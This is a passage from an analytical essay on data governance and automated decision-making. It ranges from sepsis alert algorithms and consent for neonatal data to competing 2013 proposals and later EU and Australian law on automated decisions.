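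Other alert systems do much worse. *Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar* examined older children in an ordinary hospital, where the software raised alerts for 34.3 per cent of patients and only 5.9 per cent had confirmed sepsis. The alerts were no better than chance at identifying the sick children, and clinicians' own suspicions were more accurate. Having a clinician check each alert is a weaker safeguard in such a hospital, because clinicians who see mostly false alarms may stop taking alerts seriously.

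### Consent and the stored heartbeat

Newborns can't consent to research, so someone else has to decide for them. In the HeRO trial, the University of Virginia's review board did not at first require parents' informed consent. The researchers enrolled 186 babies there before a US National Institutes of Health panel asked them to require it. Kumar and colleagues used existing hospital records under a waiver of consent. A waiver is easier to defend when the research changes nobody's treatment, but it means parents may never learn about the research.

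McGregor later addressed the reuse of babies' monitoring data for research in *A Flexible Parental Engaged Consent Model* (Choi and McGregor, 2017). Under a flexible model, parents choose which uses to allow and can change their minds later. Their choices stay attached to the data and control who can open it. This is better than asking for one signature during a frightening week in intensive care, but it leaves open what should happen when the child is old enough to have a view, perhaps fifteen years later.

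The data may still exist by then. At SickKids, Artemis kept all the raw signals for research and sent a copy to the university every day. Khazaei and colleagues estimated that the 36-bed unit would generate 8.6 terabytes a year. They removed names, addresses and exact birth dates, replaced each hospital record number with a code that only the hospital could translate, and gave age at admission as a range, such as four to seven days. They admitted that this simple method "might not be completely secure". Few people could recognise a baby from a heartbeat, but someone who knows when a baby was in the unit and what went wrong might be able to find that baby's recording if the dates are kept.

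Researchers continue to build such collections, including one from four intensive care units described in *Vital signs, demographics, and clinical events for low-birth-weight infants*. Deleting each recording when the baby goes home would remove most of the privacy risk but would also end the search for new warning signs. McGregor and colleagues refined their sepsis rule using nearly two years of stored readings from 1,151 babies, because learning what comes before an infection requires records of babies who had one.

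## Who should control the data and answer for errors

Parents who let researchers keep a recording of their baby's heartbeat can set conditions, but few shoppers or welfare recipients get that chance. The other four articles in the special issue differ on who should decide for them. The articles are easiest to compare by who would control the data, who would be held responsible for a wrong decision, and what the wronged person could do about it.

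### Leaving it to the organisations that hold the data

Hemerly, then a senior policy analyst at Google, warned in *Public Policy Considerations for Data-Driven Innovation* (2013) that regulation can do harm by preventing economic and social benefits, and she wanted policymakers to take those lost benefits into account. Her framework had three parts: privacy and security; ownership and transfer; and infrastructure and "data civics". The last term seems to mean open public data and people's ability to use it.

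Lives lost when a privacy rule stops a study are easy to overlook. Someone whom a bank wrongly turns down can complain, but nobody can name the patients the study would have saved.

Hemerly gave a more positive example in a video interview with Katina Michael. New York City was combining data from different departments to improve response times and licence distribution, as Woodie reported in *The Intersection of Public Policy and Big Data* (2013). The departments had mostly collected the data for other purposes, and Hemerly pointed out that people can hardly consent to a use nobody has thought of yet. She is right, but an organisation could still ask again once it has thought of the new use, or give up on consent and look for another safeguard. For government data, Hemerly preferred incentives to an order to publish everything, and she mentioned licences as a way to set terms.

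Under this approach, legislators set some limits and the holders of data decide the rest. Neither Hemerly's summary of her article nor the reported interview covers who should pay for mistakes, so a wronged person would presumably have to rely on existing law. Google also stood to gain from light regulation, which is a reason to want figures for the benefits at stake, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

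Tallon (2013) wrote *Corporate Governance of Big Data* for companies. He wanted data governance, the rules and roles by which a company manages its data, to balance the value of data against its risks. He also considered cost and described projection models that help managers plan for storage.

A retailer with ten years of purchase records, for example, may find that the old ones improve its forecasts slightly, but it has to store them, and thieves could steal them or an opponent in a lawsuit could demand them. A manager who weighs all this may well delete the oldest records, which also protects the customers. But Wigan and Clarke observed that organisations tended to keep everything indefinitely because storage had become so cheap, and that old indiscretions people would once have forgotten stayed on file.

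Under Tallon's approach, the company makes the decisions about data and bears its own losses, such as a fine or a lost customer. A customer's loss counts only if it also becomes a loss for the company. A wronged customer could complain or go elsewhere, but those options are little help to someone wronged by a government agency.

### A commons run by neighbours

In *Transforming Big Data into Collective Awareness*, Pitt, Bourazeri and colleagues (2013) wanted the people who produce data to govern it. They argued that communities can organise themselves to solve common problems if they combine data from sensors and social networks and treat it as a knowledge commons, held and managed together under shared rules. Pitt's group called the result "collective awareness".

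*Interactional Justice for Sustainable Management of Common-Pool Resources* (Pitt and Diaconescu, 2017) builds on that article and develops the electricity example in detail. A group of neighbouring houses has solar panels, small wind turbines and batteries. Each house makes more power than it needs on some days and less on others, so the houses do better by sharing. Their smart meters communicate with each other, and the residents decide how to divide the power.

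The rules come from Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation water. She found communities that had avoided exhausting these resources by governing themselves, though many economists expected this to require a government or private owner. She turned the features that the successful communities shared into eight design principles. Pitt and Diaconescu translated six of them into procedures that software could run.

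Suppose ten houses want 80 kilowatt-hours on a still winter evening, and the batteries hold 60. Only members can draw power, and the system assigns each a role. An equal split would be 6 kilowatt-hours each, but members can claim more on agreed grounds, perhaps because they supplied more last week or have someone ill at home. They vote on the rules for weighing these claims. If one house takes 10, the meters detect it. The penalty starts small, and the household can appeal. If the appeal doesn't settle the dispute, it goes to some form of mediation or arbitration instead of a court.

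The meters also produce data, which becomes a second commons. Some members gather readings, others check or analyse them, and others use the results, though one person can do several of these jobs. The usual reward for supplying data is the right to use the results, whereas a supermarket loyalty card gives the shopper points and the shop keeps the analysis.

The members decide on the rules and share the consequences of a bad one. A wronged member can contest a penalty, seek mediation or try to change the rule. Pitt and Diaconescu also proposed that members assess how fairly the system treats them and pool their assessments. A bad result would prompt the group to reform its rules. They described this proposal as ongoing research.

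Some evidence supports the energy half of the idea. Bourazeri, Pitt and colleagues (2013), in *Meet the Meter*, proposed an interface that would let residents run a small grid together in a virtual world. For a later doctoral thesis, *Collective awareness in self-organising socio-technical systems*, Bourazeri built a game in which players had to coordinate cuts in their consumption to avoid a shared blackout. They succeeded when the interface included visual displays, social networking, feedback and incentives. But players don't lose real electricity, so the game can't show whether neighbours would accept penalties over it or trust each other with real readings. In a community electricity trial in a British city, residents welcomed voluntary, anonymous sharing but regarded monitoring by their neighbours as an invasion of privacy, which is a problem because monitoring is one of the six rules.

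Ostrom's principles also fit the data less well than the electricity. They suit resources that run out, and a house that takes too much electricity tonight can receive less tomorrow. Copying data doesn't use it up, so the danger is that a member passes the readings to an insurer or a burglar. The group can expel that member but can't get the readings back, a small case of the irreversibility that worried Michael and Miller.

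### Treating harm like pollution

Wigan and Clarke doubted that ownership was a useful way to think about personal data. Data is neither land nor a physical object, and copyright and patents don't generally cover facts about a person. Several parties may hold copies of the same record and have some claim to it. Wigan and Clarke preferred to ask who possesses the data and, above all, who controls it. Yet in their conclusion they complained that data miners pay no royalties to individuals for "their asset, their personal data", which is an argument from ownership and weak by their own reasoning.

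In their better argument, Wigan and Clarke treat the harm to individuals as an externality. Governments were making coal-fired power stations face the cost of their pollution, and Wigan and Clarke wanted organisations that use big data to lose their "free ride" too.

A hypothetical lender shows what this would change. It replaces its loan officers with a program and saves €200,000 a year. The program wrongly refuses 500 people, who each pay €600 more to borrow elsewhere, or €300,000 in total. This example leaves out the interest the lender loses by turning away good customers. The lender and these applicants together are €100,000 worse off, but the lender itself gains, so it keeps the program. It could spend €60,000 on staff to review refusals, which would cut the errors to 100, but it has no financial reason to.

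Now suppose it has to compensate everyone it wrongly refuses.

- **Without the review**, it saves €200,000 and pays €300,000, a loss of €100,000.
- **With the review**, it saves €200,000, pays €60,000 for staff and €60,000 in compensation, and gains €80,000.

The lender keeps the program and hires the reviewers. This answers Hemerly reasonably well, because making the lender pay has improved the innovation without preventing it. Her warning still applies to cruder rules, such as a ban on automated lending, which would have lost the €80,000.

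She could also answer that benefits spill over to outsiders, as harms do. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gives the example of coronavirus patients' locations. One patient's location may be of little use, but combining many gives a better map of the outbreak, which also helps people who shared nothing. Suppose a hospital's research project earns it €50,000, benefits outsiders by €100,000 and harms the people in the records by €80,000. The project is worth a net €70,000. If the hospital must pay for the harm but receives nothing for the wider benefit, it loses €30,000 and stops the project. Anyone who wants organisations to pay for external harms should therefore be willing to subsidise external benefits, perhaps through research grants. Wigan and Clarke did not discuss this. They accepted that public health could override privacy for something like bubonic plague, but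 thought officials had stretched the argument much too far, for instance by using it to justify cancer registries.

Pollution is also easier to measure than wrong refusals. An inspector can put an instrument in a chimney, but a wrong refusal looks like a correct one until somebody investigates. If only a tenth of the wronged applicants claim compensation, the lender makes €170,000 without the review and €134,000 with it, so it goes back to skipping the review. In this example, more than a quarter of them have to claim before the review pays for itself. A right to compensation would also do little for people who never hear of the decision, unless someone had to tell them.

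Wigan and Clarke wanted law to control big data, organisations to bear the costs they cause, and individuals to have rights that are enforced. They reported growing calls for a right to have data deleted. But they did not design a regulator, a charge or a claims procedure, so it is unclear who would run such a system.

### Open to the community, closed to outsiders

Wigan and Clarke offered the Private Data Commons as a guide. This was their name for personal information that stays within a small trusted circle. People in a village had few secrets, but gossip rarely spread far. In a city, a doctor knew about a patient's health and a bank knew about the same person's money, but nobody knew everything. Accountants and solicitors used what clients told them for the clients' benefit. By Wigan and Clarke's account, this arrangement broke down as banks and welfare agencies grew and moved their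 records to distant central stores, where other organisations could find new uses for them. They wanted the law to restore the protection people had lost.

The history makes the past sound a bit fairer than it was. Someone known throughout a village for an old theft can struggle to find work there, and a bank manager who knew a family personally could turn them down out of prejudice, with no appeal in either case. Information didn't spread far beyond a small circle, but people within that circle could still treat each other unfairly.

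Both proposals use the word "commons", but for different purposes. Pitt and colleagues wanted people to pool data so that a community could learn things no household could learn alone. Wigan and Clarke valued separate circles because nobody could combine the information held in them. Both proposals would exclude non-members, since a commons on Ostrom's model also has a boundary. They differ mainly on whether to aggregate data inside it.

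Smart meters illustrate this, because both groups disliked the ones energy companies were installing. Wigan and Clarke thought they mainly served the provider, which could monitor a home closely and control individual appliances. Pitt and Diaconescu objected that residents neither own the meter nor can opt out of it, and cited an earlier paper by Wigan on the privacy concerns. They proposed opening up the meter and connecting it to the neighbours' meters. Someone who wanted a Private Data Commons would presumably keep the readings at home.

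Pooling seems the better choice where members benefit directly, can leave, and have roughly equal power. It looks much worse for something like Robodebt, because welfare recipients can't switch agencies and never had a vote on how the agency would calculate their income. A commons also gives no remedy to outsiders. If the ten houses share their readings with the police, a visitor whose movements appear in them can't use the members' dispute procedure.

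### What legislators chose

The later law closest to Wigan and Clarke's position is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the basis is a contract or consent, the person can insist on human intervention, give their view and contest the result. The regulation also lets people claim compensation for damage caused by a breach of its rules.

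A European directive had contained a right similar to Article 22 since 1995, so the article can't be credited to the special issue. Article 22 also went further than the 2013 proposals in one respect, by giving people a right to make a human reconsider a particular decision. Wigan and Clarke complained that individuals couldn't force a correction, but none of the contributors seems to have proposed such a right.

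In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended the rule to companies that only supply the score. A lender had turned down a German applicant after receiving a poor rating from SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit agency. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the rating, the agency explained its method in general terms but kept the weighting secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled on 7 December that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without this ruling, the applicant might get no explanation, because the lender may not know how the score works and the agency would have no duty to explain it.

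This fits the externality argument well, because the agency is often the only party able to find and fix the error. But none of the 2013 proposals would make a supplier of scores answer as if it had taken the decision. Under the ruling, lenders may also be able to avoid Article 22 by treating a score as only one of several serious considerations.

In February 2025 the same court ruled in a case where a phone company had refused a customer in Austria a contract costing €10 a month. It held that people in this position are entitled to an understandable explanation of how the system used their data, and that a complicated formula is not enough. If the company claims trade secrets, a court or regulator must weigh them against the customer's rights.

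The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires more work before a decision is made. It treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness or their eligibility for public benefits as "high-risk". Their makers must manage risks, check the quality of the data, keep records and design the system so that people can oversee it. These duties are rather like Tallon's data governance, except that they are compulsory and the company must consider risks to other people's health, safety and rights as well as to itself. The Act's testing requirements resemble Wigan and Clarke's demand that organisations test inferences before acting on them. The special issue does not seem to propose duties specifically for the makers of a system, as opposed to the organisations using it, which is a little surprising given that it went mainly to engineers.

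Those duties are not yet in force. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as some medical devices. The European Commission had argued for a delay partly because technical standards were late and partly to reduce the burden on companies. Hemerly would have recognised the second reason, though nothing suggests her article influenced it.

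The Act leaves two gaps. Fines for breaking it can be large, but they go to public authorities, and the Commission has dropped a separate proposal that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to win compensation. The Act's definition of AI also generally excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, so it would probably not cover one that simply divides a year's income by 26.

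Australia's new rule avoids that problem because it covers any computer program. It takes effect on 10 December 2026. The *ADM Issues Paper* (2026) from the OAIC, the country's privacy regulator, describes it as a transparency obligation that Parliament added to the Privacy Act in 2024. Organisations must state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information their programs use and what kinds of decisions the programs help to make, if those decisions could significantly affect people's rights or interests. Hamilton Locke's *Transparency in automated decision-making* points out that the duty isn't limited to fully automated decisions, so an agency can't avoid it by having an official approve each result. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act*, the duty also covers new decisions that rely on old data, so it applies to repurposed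 data.

MinterEllison's *OAIC seeks feedback on automated decision making* reports that the regulator planned to publish guidance by September 2026, and Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Automated decision-making* predicts broader reforms later. For now this is the lightest of the three laws and perhaps the easiest to reconcile with Hemerly's warning, since it prohibits nothing. It only partly addresses Wigan and Clarke's complaint about decisions that people never hear of. Someone who reads the policy will learn that a program helps to decide cases like theirs, but not whether it got theirs wrong, and the new duty gives them no right to a human review. In the lending example, the lender would have a financial reason to hire its reviewers only if a paragraph in a privacy policy led more than a quarter of the wronged applicants to come forward and they also had a right to compensation.
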